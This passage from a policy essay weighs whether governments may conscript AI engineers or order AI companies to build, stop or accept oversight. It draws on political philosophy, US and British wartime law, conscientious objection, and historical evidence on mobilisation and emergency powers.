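Cécile Fabre, in *Whose Body Is It Anyway?* (2006), goes further than Stanczyk in one respect. She agrees with Nozick that anyone who supports taxation must accept some conscription of labour, but concludes that both can be just. Gheaus explains in a review of the same title that Fabre thinks people in need have a right to others' services when the market cannot supply them, as long as the helpers can still lead flourishing lives. Fabre proposes a year of civilian service, on a subsistence allowance, for every able-bodied citizen.

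Fabre's scheme avoids singling anyone out because everyone serves, but for the same reason it would not put many AI specialists where a government wanted them. She does not want the better-off to buy their way out, yet the only penalty she proposes is a fine, which Gheaus says amounts to letting them do so. A highly paid engineer could easily pay it. The limit on how much a helper must sacrifice is more useful, because it can distinguish a year in a laboratory, which would leave most engineers' lives intact, from ten years, which might not.

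Libertarians usually reject such claims on other people's bodies. But Eyal (2009), in *Is the Body Special?*, notes that both left- and right-libertarians make an exception for "looming catastrophes". The conquest of a nation or the extinction of humanity would surely count.

Scholars also disagree about whether an emergency makes such an order rightful or merely excusable. Blake (2017), in *On emergencies and emigration*, holds that a state may stop skilled workers from leaving only as an emergency measure, if at all, and that it still owes them something afterwards. Kollar (2017), in *What is wrong with the emergency justification of compulsory medical service?*, replies that Blake's idea of an emergency is vague and that states may limit liberties temporarily without one. Blake's view seems better suited to engineers because it gives the government a reason to compensate them and to end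 the order, while Kollar's would make it easier to treat their service as routine.

Whether a draft of engineers is justified depends on the facts as much as on principle. Sager (2016), in *Productive justice and compulsory service*, points out that the case for compelling skilled workers to stay in poor countries rests on the assumptions that their departure does harm, that its benefits do not make up for the harm, and that compulsion would reduce it. A government that wanted to draft engineers would have to show something similar. Taking them from a company that protects hospitals against hackers, for example, might weaken that protection while strengthening another defence.

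### What the US Constitution allows

The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. Men who had refused to register for the draft of 1917 argued that it also banned conscription. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their appeal in *Arver v. United States* (1918), the lead decision in the Selective Draft Law Cases. Chief Justice Edward White wrote that the idea of a just government includes the citizen's "reciprocal obligation" to give military service when the country needs it. He dismissed the servitude argument in one sentence, as "refuted by its mere statement".

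Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Selective Draft Law Cases* notes that the decision was unanimous and that most state courts had upheld the federal draft during the Civil War. Lawfare nevertheless calls White's opinion "rambling, barely-coherent", and the opinion gives little guidance on where the citizen's obligation ends.

Two other Supreme Court cases support different answers. In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), the Court let Florida require able-bodied men to work on the roads for six days a year, though they could send a substitute or pay three dollars instead. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), it struck down a Florida law that presumed fraud when a worker took an advance on his wages and then left. Justice Jackson wrote that a worker's main defence against oppressive conditions is the right to change employers. A skills draft would remove that defence for far longer than six days. But *Butler*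 concerned a duty to the public, while *Pollock* concerned a debt to a private employer, so a court might follow *Butler* if the engineer worked for the government and *Pollock* if she worked for a company.

Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by putting engineers in uniform. The army did something similar during the Manhattan Project. From 1943, its Special Engineer Detachment assigned soldiers with scientific or technical training, many of them draftees, to the project's sites. About 1,800 were at Los Alamos by 1945. They lived in barracks on army pay, while the civilians they worked with earned much more for similar work and could leave, as Rotblat did. A country with a general draft can therefore run a skills draft without passing another law.

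### What legislatures have been willing to pass

Britain went furthest, passing the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act through Parliament in a single day, 22 May 1940, two days after German troops reached the Channel. The Labour leader Clement Attlee, introducing it for the government, told the House of Commons that the power to direct labour covered everybody, not only workmen. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 22 May 1940 vol 361 cc154-85* (1940), he promised that an engineer sent to do engineering would get an engineer's pay, while a professional man sent to do manual work would get a manual worker's. He also announced a 100 per cent tax on excess profits so that nobody would gain from the emergency.

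The socialist James Maxton complained that Attlee was precise about taking people's labour but vague about taking property. William Gallacher, a Communist, said the working class had had no say in the policies that led to the crisis. The Conservative Herbert Williams supported the powers but warned that officials, not ministers, would give most of the orders. He said the military had just taken 160 public service vehicles and a hundred were already in for repair. UK Parliament's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940* reports that some historians see the Act as a largely symbolic gesture meant to intimidate the enemy.

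In December 1943, Britain began drafting young men into its coal mines, which were short of workers. Officials drew numbers to decide which men due for call-up would work in the mines instead of joining the forces. These conscripts were called Bevin Boys, after the Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin. The ballot took more than 20,000 men, and some who refused went to prison. It spread the burden fairly because it mostly ignored skill. A fit young man could learn to haul coal in a few weeks, though the scheme spared men whom the forces wanted for flying or for certain skilled trades.

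The United States came close to directing civilians into essential jobs but never did. In January 1944 President Roosevelt asked for a national service law, arguing that everyone shared the duty to serve when the nation's life was in peril. A year later the House of Representatives voted 246 to 165 for a bill to keep men aged 18 to 45 in essential jobs or send them to new ones. Unions and manufacturers opposed it. The Senate preferred a much weaker bill, and a compromise passed the House by 167 votes to 160. On 3 April 1945, with Germany close to defeat, the Senate rejected the compromise by 46 to 29.

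During a national rail strike in May 1946, Truman asked Congress for power to draft workers who struck against the government into the army. The proposal had more to do with disciplining strikers than with using their skills. The strike ended while he was speaking, but the House approved his bill the same day by 306 votes to 13. In the Senate, the Republican Robert Taft led the opposition, and four days later senators removed the draft provision by 70 votes to 13. Almost none of the arguments for compulsion applied, because the war was over and the strikers threatened the economy, not the survival of the nation. The House vote shows how easily a legislature can approve compulsion anyway when people are angry.

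In September 1950, during the Korean War, Congress passed a skills draft for doctors. The law made medical workers register up to age 50, well beyond the ordinary draft age. The government first called those who had trained at public expense or avoided service in the Second World War by studying, and who had then served little or not at all. This is close to the exchange that Stanczyk recommends. In *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted that a doctor drafted under the law was entitled to medical duties. An engineer could fairly ask for engineering work, since her skill would be the only reason for drafting her.

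Few AI researchers have such a clear debt. A government could create one by paying for students' doctorates on condition that they serve in an emergency. It would then also have a list of people who had agreed in advance.

The Selective Service System, the agency that would run an American draft, has kept plans for drafting health workers since the late 1980s. In 2003 its officials suggested to the Pentagon that the agency might also register people with other scarce skills, including computer specialists and linguists, up to the age of 34. The Pentagon did not take up the idea. Either draft would need a new law.

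Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, ordinarily forbids forced labour under Article 12. Article 12a, which the West German parliament added in 1968, lets the state assign men liable for military service to civilian defence jobs during a "state of defence". Legislators may then also restrict people's freedom to leave their jobs. Declaring a state of defence normally takes a two-thirds vote in the Bundestag and the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. It also requires an armed attack or the imminent threat of one, so a government could not use the article to direct engineers merely because a rival might lead in AI five years later. That limit seems right, though it could mean the government drafts engineers too late to build a weapon that takes years.

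### Objecting to one war or one weapon

American law exempts general objectors, who oppose all war, from military service, but not selective objectors, who oppose a particular war. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that Congress could limit the exemption in this way. Most engineers who refuse military work would not qualify, because someone who would build air defences but refuses to work on mass surveillance is not a pacifist.

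During the Vietnam War, the Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray tried to persuade a presidential commission on the draft to exempt selective objectors, but he lost to the majority, as he describes in *Selective Conscientious Objection* (Murray, 1967). He thought he could "just about make the moral case" for the war, but he argued that conscience and the old doctrine of the just war both require people to judge each war separately.

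Murray set demanding conditions for objectors. A citizen should presume that the community's decision is just until he is sure it is not, and he bears the burden of proof. He should state his case before a panel of competent judges and show that his objection is moral, not merely political. An engineer who thinks a missile costs too much has a political objection, but one who thinks its unreliable software will make it hit schools has a moral objection, even though she would need technical evidence to support it.

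Murray's burden of proof seems too heavy for secret work. He derived it from the requirement that a community declare its wars openly, after a proper decision and before the judgement of mankind. Nobody declares a classified weapons programme openly, and an engineer may be unable to explain her objection without breaking the law. She would need to explain it to a panel with security clearance, which should give her more benefit of the doubt than Murray gave the draftees.

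*Legalizing Selective Conscientious Objection* (Clifford, 2011) defends selective objection partly on the Kantian ground that a state treats people as mere means to its ends when it makes them fight in a war they believe unjust. It also argues that soldiers should object as soon as they reach that judgement and stay at their posts until the army has ruled on the objection. Engineers could reasonably follow the same rule. But they may work on one component for months before learning what the system is for, so a late objection is not always a sign of bad faith.

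If most specialists claimed an exemption, the laboratory could be left without the staff it needs, which would be a serious problem in a real emergency. The government could reduce this problem by offering other useful work, such as securing power stations. If almost everyone who understood a weapon still refused to build it, legislators would have good reason to ask what those people knew about it.

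### Whether a right to quit is enough

Where no draft exists, an engineer can protect her conscience by resigning. In *The Danger of Vibe Patriotism in Defense Tech*, Buchheim-Jurisson (2026), an Air Force veteran who invests in defence companies, treats this freedom as the decisive difference between civilians in the defence industry and soldiers. The civilian may lose money or friends by leaving, but she breaks no law. He objects to companies that describe their work as "service", because the word lets influential people claim to share the burdens of war while others face the danger.

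Some engineers are less free to quit than others. An engineer on an American work visa may have only 60 days to find another employer before she has to leave the country. In *Complicit by Design*, the software engineer Chris describes start-ups whose bosses declared themselves "at war" with competitors. He recalls colleagues who lost their jobs after raising ethical questions. Managers told everyone else to leave if they disliked the new culture. Many did, because jobs were plentiful, but he met the same attitude at other companies. If a government compelled every large AI company to take military work, an engineer might have to leave her profession to avoid it.

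Quitting also does little to stop the work. When Google's staff protested against Project Maven in 2018, about a dozen resigned, while some 4,000 signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. The letter probably mattered more than the resignations, though Google presumably also feared that more people would leave. Under a skills draft, the staff could still have signed a letter, but they could not have threatened to resign.

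In March 2026 dozens of scientists at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) quotes their view that today's best AI systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Their warning is more credible because they wrote in their personal capacities and their employers, as Anthropic's competitors, stood to gain from its exclusion. They spoke publicly while keeping their jobs. An engineer directed to work for the government might not be free to do so, especially if she had been put in uniform. A law that directs engineers should therefore protect their right to report dangers to legislators, even if it removes their right to quit.

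### Reserves of willing experts

A government can often get help without compulsion. In June 2025 the US Army created Detachment 201, a reserve unit for technology executives, and commissioned its first four members as lieutenant colonels. They came from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, and agreed to serve about 120 hours a year. The unit may help generals choose software, but four executives are too few to staff a laboratory, and some of them work for companies that sell to the Army.

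*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a larger National AI Reserve Corps of experts from companies, universities and non-profits, whom the government would vet in advance. They would train together and have job protections like those of military reservists, and the government could call them up within days. Even the government's faster hiring routes now routinely take three to six months.

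The obstacles the report describes would also slow a draft. Most of the relevant experts work outside government. Many are not American citizens and so cannot get a security clearance, and the highest clearances can take citizens more than a year. Some own shares that create conflicts of interest. A drafted engineer might therefore spend her first months of compulsory service waiting for a clearance.

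A reserve could also include some compulsion. Military reservists volunteer, but once they sign up they must come when called. Engineers who joined on the same terms, with a written list of the kinds of work they would not do, could hardly complain that being called up was unfair. In 2020 a national commission set up by Congress recommended voluntary ways of calling on people with critical skills, including a roster. Too few people might join, particularly if the pay were poor or they distrusted the president. Congress could then raise the pay or narrow the range of work before it considered forcing anyone. It would also know roughly how many more people it needed.

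## What past mobilisations achieved and whether the powers were returned

A government that offers better pay before it forces anyone assumes that willing people will do the work about as well as people who are forced to. Past mobilisations give some evidence on whether this is true, and on whether governments give up compulsory powers once the danger has passed. This evidence helps estimate two numbers in the rule for weighing an uncertain threat: q, the added chance that compulsion averts the disaster, and a, the chance that officials abuse the power.

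### American factories in the Second World War

American industry built 296,000 aircraft and 102,000 tanks in four years, by the Naval History and Heritage Command's count. Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) follows two businessmen, William Knudsen of General Motors and the builder Henry Kaiser. According to Kirkus Reviews, Herman credits the voluntary cooperation of businesses rather than competent federal direction. But a book about two exceptional men cannot show how ordinary suppliers would have behaved. A comparison with Germany is also inconclusive. *Armed and Prosperous*, the Washington Examiner's review of the book, credits American free enterprise but concedes that Germany's state-run armaments industry expanded aircraft production enough to surprise the Allies. Germany did so partly with millions of forced foreign workers.

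Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) gives much more credit to the state. The federal government financed nearly three-quarters of the more than $26 billion in new capital investment during the war, much of it through the Defense Plant Corporation. Jesse Jones, who ran its parent agency, boasted that the corporation's investment covered 96 per cent of the nation's synthetic rubber capacity and 71 per cent of its capacity for aircraft and their engines (figures quoted by the Independent Institute). Jones was not neutral, but other estimates also suggest that the state's share was large. The economist Alexander Field calculates that counting government-owned plant raises the stock of manufacturing capital in 1944 by half.

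State ownership did not necessarily involve compulsion. The corporation kept title to the factories and leased them to private firms, which could buy them after the war. American Affairs explains that the government thereby took on the risk that a plant would be worthless in peacetime, which firms had refused to bear. A company could turn down a lease it disliked. So even if Wilson is right about the importance of public money, that does not show that force achieved much.

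The government also used compulsion. It stopped civilian car production in February 1942, rationed metals, and recovered excess profits. It also seized plants, though often to settle labour disputes, as at Montgomery Ward. The Controlled Materials Plan, the best-known scheme for allocating metals, began only in the spring of 1943. Economic mobilisation peaked that November, so the plan cannot explain most of the build-up, although cruder priority systems had been running since before Pearl Harbor.

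Reviewers disagree about Wilson's evidence. Jaworski (2017) finds him convincing on the neglected contribution of small firms and subcontractors. Duncan (2017) thinks Wilson underrates the large corporations, which dominated the main contracts, and that his evidence "does not definitively resolve the issue".

Field asked how efficiently the factories worked. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025), he describes his estimates of total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital that went into it:

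productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

US manufacturing productivity rose by 3.05 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 1.4 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948. The fall was steeper during the war, at 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945, according to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023). Factories had to switch suddenly to products they had never made, and shortages led firms to hoard materials and repeatedly interrupted production.

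The wartime productivity estimates are uncertain because about 40 per cent of manufacturing in 1944 went into munitions, which had no ordinary market price. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was also three times as useful, the price of bombers had not risen after adjusting for quality, and estimated productivity is much higher. Field avoids most of this problem by comparing 1941 with 1948, when factories made mainly civilian goods. The economist Robert Gordon is still not persuaded by Field and credits the war with laying the foundations for later growth.

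Field's results undermine the idea that wartime controls made industry unusually efficient. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, concludes that the United States converted its economy "through hard work and spending lots of money". Field's results do not show that compulsion works worse than payment, since a sudden change of products would have been costly however the government brought it about.

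The United States fought the Second World War without a law directing civilians to jobs, which is good evidence that a rich country can fight a long war without one. But the military draft put indirect pressure on workers, because a man in an essential job could often avoid call-up by staying in it. The country also had many unemployed people to hire, and Rockoff notes that unemployment was 10.9 per cent in May 1940 and 1.5 per cent by August 1945. A government that needed AI researchers now would have no similar reserve to hire from.

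### Soviet and German engineers

Compelled engineering was especially harsh in the Soviet Union, where from about 1930 the secret police ran design bureaus staffed by prisoners. Asif Siddiqi's *Scientists and Specialists in the Gulag* (2015) places these bureaus, known as *sharashki*, in the longer history of a state that needed its technical experts but did not trust them.

Some of the prisoners did excellent work. Vladimir Petlyakov led the design of what became the Pe-2 dive bomber, of which Soviet factories built more than 11,000, and Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2 bomber. These aircraft show that forced engineers can produce good designs. The prisoners did well partly because a successful design was their best hope of release, and the police freed Petlyakov in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941. Both men had also been leading designers before their arrests, so their prison work should be compared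 with what they would have built if they had been free.

Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* presents the arrests as a way to extract work from experts whom the Bolsheviks distrusted. If that was the purpose, the police pursued it wastefully. In 1938 they shot the director and the chief engineer of the institute developing Soviet rockets. Another of its engineers, Sergei Korolev, nearly died in a Siberian labour camp before the police moved him to a prison bureau. He later led the programme that launched Sputnik. Prisoners' memoirs come from survivors, which makes the bureaus look more productive than the system that filled them.

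On 22 October 1946, Soviet troops rounded up more than 2,000 German specialists and took them to the Soviet Union with their families, mostly without warning. The rocket engineers, under Helmut Gröttrup, ended up on an island in a lake north-west of Moscow. They helped launch captured V-2 missiles in 1947 and designed larger ones, but the Soviet Union never built those designs. Officials kept the Germans away from Korolev's team to protect secrecy, and sent most of the group home by the end of 1953. German and Austrian engine designers at Kuibyshev were more useful, helping to develop the engine of the Tu-95 bomber, which Russia still flies.

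Under Operation Paperclip, the United States hired about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists. The best known was Wernher von Braun, whose team developed the Army's Redstone missile and later the Saturn V rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. That record looks much better than Gröttrup's, but consent does not explain the whole difference. Von Braun and many of the leading rocket engineers had surrendered to the Americans, so the United States had the stronger team from the start. It also gave them important work and eventually citizenship. Their choice was not entirely free either, since Germany was in ruins and the Army at first kept them under guard in Texas.

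A comparison of the two countries' rocket programmes would even suggest the opposite, because the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, mainly with its own engineers, some of them former prisoners who had since been freed. The German cases show more clearly that a state wastes experts when it will not trust them with its real work. Drafted AI researchers could be wasted in the same way if officials suspected them of disloyalty because they had tried to refuse.

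Paperclip recruited people instead of compelling them, but it still involved wrongdoing. Von Braun had been an SS officer, and concentration camp prisoners had built his V-2s in conditions that killed thousands. American officials toned down the files of some recruits so that they could enter the country.

### The Defense Production Act in the pandemic

General Motors delivered 30,000 ventilators by the start of September 2020 under a $489 million contract. It had begun preparing before Trump's order, so the order may have added little beyond priority for parts.

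An order does not guarantee a good price either. The government used the Act in a contract with Philips for 43,000 ventilators at about $15,000 each. In July 2020, Democratic investigators in the House of Representatives reported that an earlier contract had set a price of about $3,300 for a similar machine. They estimated that the government was overpaying by as much as $500 million. Philips denied overcharging. The health department cancelled the rest of the order after receiving about 12,300 machines.

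In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, James Baker, the former military judge, describes the Trump administration's use of the Act as neither strategic nor transparent (Baker, 2021). He prefers the Biden administration's "friendly" approach, in which officials worked with industry to determine what they needed. For instance, they used priority contracts to help Merck make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. This suggests that an order can help a willing company by moving it to the front of the queue for supplies, but the Merck case is weak evidence of what an order can get from an unwilling company.

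The meatpacking order shows how an order to a company can affect its staff. On 28 April 2020, after outbreaks had closed several large slaughterhouses, Trump used the Act to give his agriculture secretary power to keep meat plants running. In 2022 a House select subcommittee published documents showing that the industry had sent officials a draft of a similar order a week before Trump issued his. The big meat companies wanted protection from lawsuits and from local health departments that might close their plants.

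By 9 June the Agriculture Department reported that plants were back to more than 95 per cent of the previous year's capacity. New screening and protective equipment had also helped, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the order. The same House subcommittee found that at least 59,000 workers at the five largest companies caught the virus between March 2020 and February 2021, and that at least 269 died. Those figures include infections from before the order, so they do not measure its effects.

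In *Livestock plants and COVID-19 transmission* (2020), Charles Taylor, Christopher Boulos and Douglas Almond came closer to measuring the harm of keeping plants open. They compared American counties with and without large plants and linked the plants to between 236,000 and 310,000 infections by late July, most of them in the surrounding community. Counties where a plant had closed temporarily had fewer cases. The counties may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the policy did much more harm than the workers' infections alone.

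The workers could legally resign, but officials in Iowa warned that those who refused to return to work could lose their unemployment benefits. The president's priority power excludes employment contracts, but this gave the workers little practical protection, because they needed the wages and the government had compelled, or at least encouraged, the company to stay open. An AI engineer with savings could leave more easily.

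### Making a known product and inventing a new one

Most of this evidence is about production. A ventilator maker has drawings to follow, and an inspector can test the finished machine. Even the wartime synthetic rubber programme mostly scaled up existing knowledge, though many people remember it as a triumph of invention. Rockoff explains that the government chose a rubber that German chemists had developed in the late 1920s.

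Rockoff also reports the patent record of his father, who was the chief chemist of a rubber company and advised the War Production Board. He filed about 0.8 successful patents a year before the war, 0.5 a year from 1942 to 1945 and 1.8 a year from 1946 to 1960. One chemist's record proves very little, and nobody had compelled him. But the figures illustrate a loss that production totals don't measure, the research that experts would have done if the emergency had not taken their time.

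The Covid-19 vaccines are a better guide to new technology. The American government paid for research in some cases and promised to buy doses in others, including $1.95 billion for Pfizer's first 100 million. It did not order any scientist to work on them. It did use compulsion further down the supply chain. According to Baker, officials used priority orders eighteen times to direct raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics warned patients of a shortage of its drug for thyroid eye disease because the government had required the factory that filled its vials to put vaccines first.

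The Manhattan Project could have provided a direct test, because drafted soldiers with technical training worked at Los Alamos beside civilians who were free to leave. But nobody seems to have measured whether the soldiers contributed less, and any comparison would have to account for their being generally younger and more junior. The prison bureaus show that frightened engineers can improve a known kind of machine, but they are weaker evidence about a field where nobody yet knows which approach will work.

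For AI, the evidence therefore supports ordering companies to supply existing computing power or an existing model more than it supports ordering them to discover something. Running a model for the army is much like filling any other priority order. A new kind of system would depend on researchers' ideas, and the evidence so far suggests that money and trust are a safer way to get those than compulsion.

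### Higgs and the ratchet

The American economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known reason to expect emergency powers to last. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the American government grows in each crisis and then shrinks, but not all the way back to the size it would otherwise have been, a pattern he called a ratchet. Laws and agencies survive, courts approve new powers, and people get used to them. During the First World War, for example, Congress created a corporation to lend to war industries, and in 1932 it used that corporation as a model for fighting the Depression. Higgs also thought that governments turn to compulsion in a crisis partly because it hides the cost, much as Friedman said of the draft.

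Higgs relied on historical case studies and focused more on the scope of government authority than on its spending. This makes his thesis richer but harder to test, because there is no agreed way to measure authority. Spending figures only partly support it. Federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of national output in 1940 to more than 40 per cent in 1944, then fell to under 12 per cent in 1948. It rose again with the Korean War and stayed well above its 1948 level, but by then the United States faced a new rival with nuclear weapons.

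Evidence from other rich countries also makes it hard to attribute most of the growth of government to crises. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the world. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule disputed the related claim that civil liberties lost in emergencies do not return. They argued that its supporters had not convincingly explained why powers should grow easily but not shrink. Their criticism has some force against Higgs too, although he did offer an explanation, which was that crises change beliefs and set legal precedents.

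### States of emergency and democratic decline

Political scientists have also tested the broader worry that emergencies damage democracy itself. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. In the revised version, *Autocratization by Decree*, published in a journal in 2021, the figure is 75 per cent. They measured decline using ratings by more than 3,000 country experts, and found 54 cases of serious erosion or breakdown. They also accounted for differences such as economic development and inequality.

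Serious decline is rare, so an increase of 75 per cent is small in absolute terms. If, for illustration, 2 democracies in 100 began to decline in an ordinary year, 3.5 in 100 would do so under a state of emergency. But Lührmann and Rooney report that 86 per cent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy (*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, Good Authority, 2019).

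But the causes may run the other way. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and turmoil makes a country more likely both to declare one and to lose its democracy. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this when they compare emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom as well as a danger. In Turkey, one of their examples, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used the emergency he declared after the failed coup of 2016 to dismiss more than 140,000 people from their jobs, but democracy had been weakening there for years before that.

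Natural disasters help separate the two explanations because leaders cannot cause them. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* examined established democracies between 1973 and 2018. It found that democratic decline was linked to emergencies that followed domestic, man-made events, but not to those that followed natural disasters. This suggests that the leader's motives and the kind of crisis matter more than the existence of special powers. However, disaster powers also tend to be narrower and shorter-lived, which could explain the same result. Peltz found less abuse where the high court was independent and the opposition could investigate the government.

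Experts' ratings may also exaggerate the effect, because an expert who hears that a government has declared an emergency might mark the country down for that reason alone. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng found little sign of a worldwide democratic decline over the previous decade when they used objective indicators, such as how often incumbents win elections, instead of experts' judgements.

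None of these studies isolates laws that compel companies or engineers. A priority order for ventilators is a much narrower power than rule by decree, and it would be wrong to use 75 per cent in the rule as the chance of abuse. The studies give a better reason to worry about compulsion by a government that is already attacking its courts and critics than by one that is not.

### What became of particular powers

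The record of individual laws is more mixed than either Higgs or his critics would suggest.

| Power | Began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| British direction of labour | 1940 | Relaxed after the war, revived in 1947, ended in 1950 |
| British ban on strikes | 1940 | Ended in 1951 |
| British identity cards | 1939 | Ended in 1952 |
| American requisition and wage and price controls under the DPA | 1950 | Lapsed in 1953 |
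| American priority orders under the DPA | 1950 | Still in force |
| American government monopoly on owning fissile material | 1946 | Ended in 1964 |
| American secrecy over nuclear weapons information | 1946 | Still in force |

Britain gave up the power to direct labour, but only after using it for trade policy. Parliament had granted the power when German troops were at the Channel. In October 1947 the country was short of dollars and needed workers in export industries, so the Labour government brought back limits on hiring and the power to direct people to jobs. Ministers directed only a few dozen people to new work before they dropped the scheme. The same government used the wartime strike ban to prosecute gas workers in 1950 and dockers in 1951. Britain remained a democracy throughout, and voters, unions and judges all helped to end the controls.

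The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a closer precedent for a new technology. Congress passed it in peacetime, a year after the end of the war that had justified the bomb programme. The Act transferred the programme from the Army to a civilian commission, made the government the only legal owner of fissile material, and banned private patents on atomic weapons. It also made information about weapons and the production of fissile material secret by default, so a physicist working alone with no government money could commit a crime by publishing their own idea.

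Congress later loosened some of the control, allowing private companies to own reactors under licence from 1954 and the fuel from 1964. The secrecy rules remained, and in 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case when other publications released similar information.

The Act's long life may have been justified, since nuclear weapons stayed dangerous after Germany and Japan surrendered, and few people would want plutonium sold freely. The reason for control had shifted from a rival's use of the technology to the danger of the technology itself. A government that took over an AI laboratory to beat a rival would probably also find reasons to keep it after the race ended. Legislators who want a takeover to be temporary would have to define in advance when the danger is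 over.

Congress let the DPA's harshest powers lapse within three years of passing it, and Baker notes that only three of the original seven parts survive. Compulsion under the Act has since become routine and mild. The Defense Department alone uses priority ratings more than 300,000 times a year. But presidents have invoked the Act for more and more purposes. Biden used it in 2022 to support the manufacture of heat pumps and solar panels, and Trump has since used it for fossil fuels.

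The money comes from a $1 billion fund that Congress created in July 2025, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The Energy Department has set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California. In October 2026 it announced $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York, which state officials had opposed. Trump had already declared that natural gas capacity was critical to American defence. Roll Call reports that several of the announcements took place beside Republican candidates in competitive races.

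These subsidies compelled nobody, but they show how far "national defense" can stretch, even under a law that Congress has renewed more than 50 times and could have narrowed each time. That is discouraging evidence for relying on an expiry date to contain a power over engineers. However, Congress has always been able to renew the Act by ordinary vote, whereas Ackerman proposed requiring a larger majority for each successive renewal.

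## Ordering companies to stop, and taking them over

Governments have mostly used compulsory powers to increase the supply of goods such as aircraft, ventilators or meat. When a technology is the danger, survival may depend on limiting it. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer warned that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

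### Forbidding work and commanding it

An order to stop seems easier to justify than an order to build, because it removes one option and leaves the rest. An engineer forbidden to train a large AI model can still write accounting software, teach or take a year off, but she can do none of these if the government orders her to train one. Mill's rule against harming others applies directly to a ban on dangerous experiments, so the ban doesn't need his further argument that people owe society something in return for its protection.

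A ban also makes nobody complicit. An engineer who disagrees with it has to live under a policy she thinks is mistaken, but she doesn't have to build anything she thinks is wrong. She may believe that patients will die without the new medicines her research would have led to. That is a serious complaint, but a doctor who isn't allowed to prescribe an unapproved drug can make the same one, and few people think drug regulation violates his conscience.

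*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a ban could develop from ordinary safety law. Companies would first notify the government of their largest training runs, the computations that produce a new model. Later they would submit risk assessments, and eventually they might need a regulator's approval before starting a run. Belfield compares this with the approval that rocket launches and some biological experiments require.

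The comparison works less well for a long halt, because a rocket company can expect to launch once it has satisfied the regulator. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they call for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work until researchers have good grounds for thinking it safe to resume, which they say could take decades. A halt that long would end careers and probably companies.

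A company that is ordered to stop work may not be compensated for its losses. In October 1942 the US War Production Board ordered gold mines that it considered nonessential to close, hoping that the miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the mine owners nothing, partly because it had never taken possession of the mines. A company can therefore be worse off under an order to stop than under a requisition. The gold order also shows that a government can use a ban to push workers toward other jobs without ordering them to take those jobs.

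A halt may also let a rival take the lead. On 21 May 2026, Trump was due to sign an order giving the government 90 days to review powerful models before their release. He cancelled the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks told him that the delay would slow American laboratories in their competition with China, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. The version he signed in June makes the review voluntary and limits it to 30 days. Since the president would not accept a 90-day review, a halt lasting years would be much harder to win.

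The objection holds even if China's lead is not the main worry. If advanced AI would endanger humanity whoever built it, a halt in one country would avert little of the danger while a rival kept building, so q in the rule for uncertain threats would be small. Such a halt might still gain time, because other countries learn from the leading laboratories, and it might make an agreement easier to reach. Barnett and Scher accept that a lasting halt has to be international. They want governments to start by building an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to monitor AI chips and enforce a halt if governments ever choose one. This seems sensible even if one doubts that a halt will be necessary, because the switch stops nobody's work until governments use it.

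### Government directors and a defiant president

The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, published in 2023, argued that the president could act against dangerous AI without waiting for Congress. Technology executives had just signed an open letter asking companies to pause. The article argued that this was naive because the profit motive would keep companies from pausing. It said that whole fleets would stay on the ground if the risk of an airliner crashing neared 5 per cent, and cited a similar estimate of the chance that AI would exterminate humanity. Unlike the risk of a crash, which safety officials can estimate by counting past crashes, the figure for AI is a guess.

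Under the proposal, the president would declare an emergency and appoint independent directors, paid by the government, to the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. They could not vote, but they could read every internal document about AI development and would report regularly on risks to national security. The president would pass the reports to Congress. The order would expire after a year unless the government renewed it.

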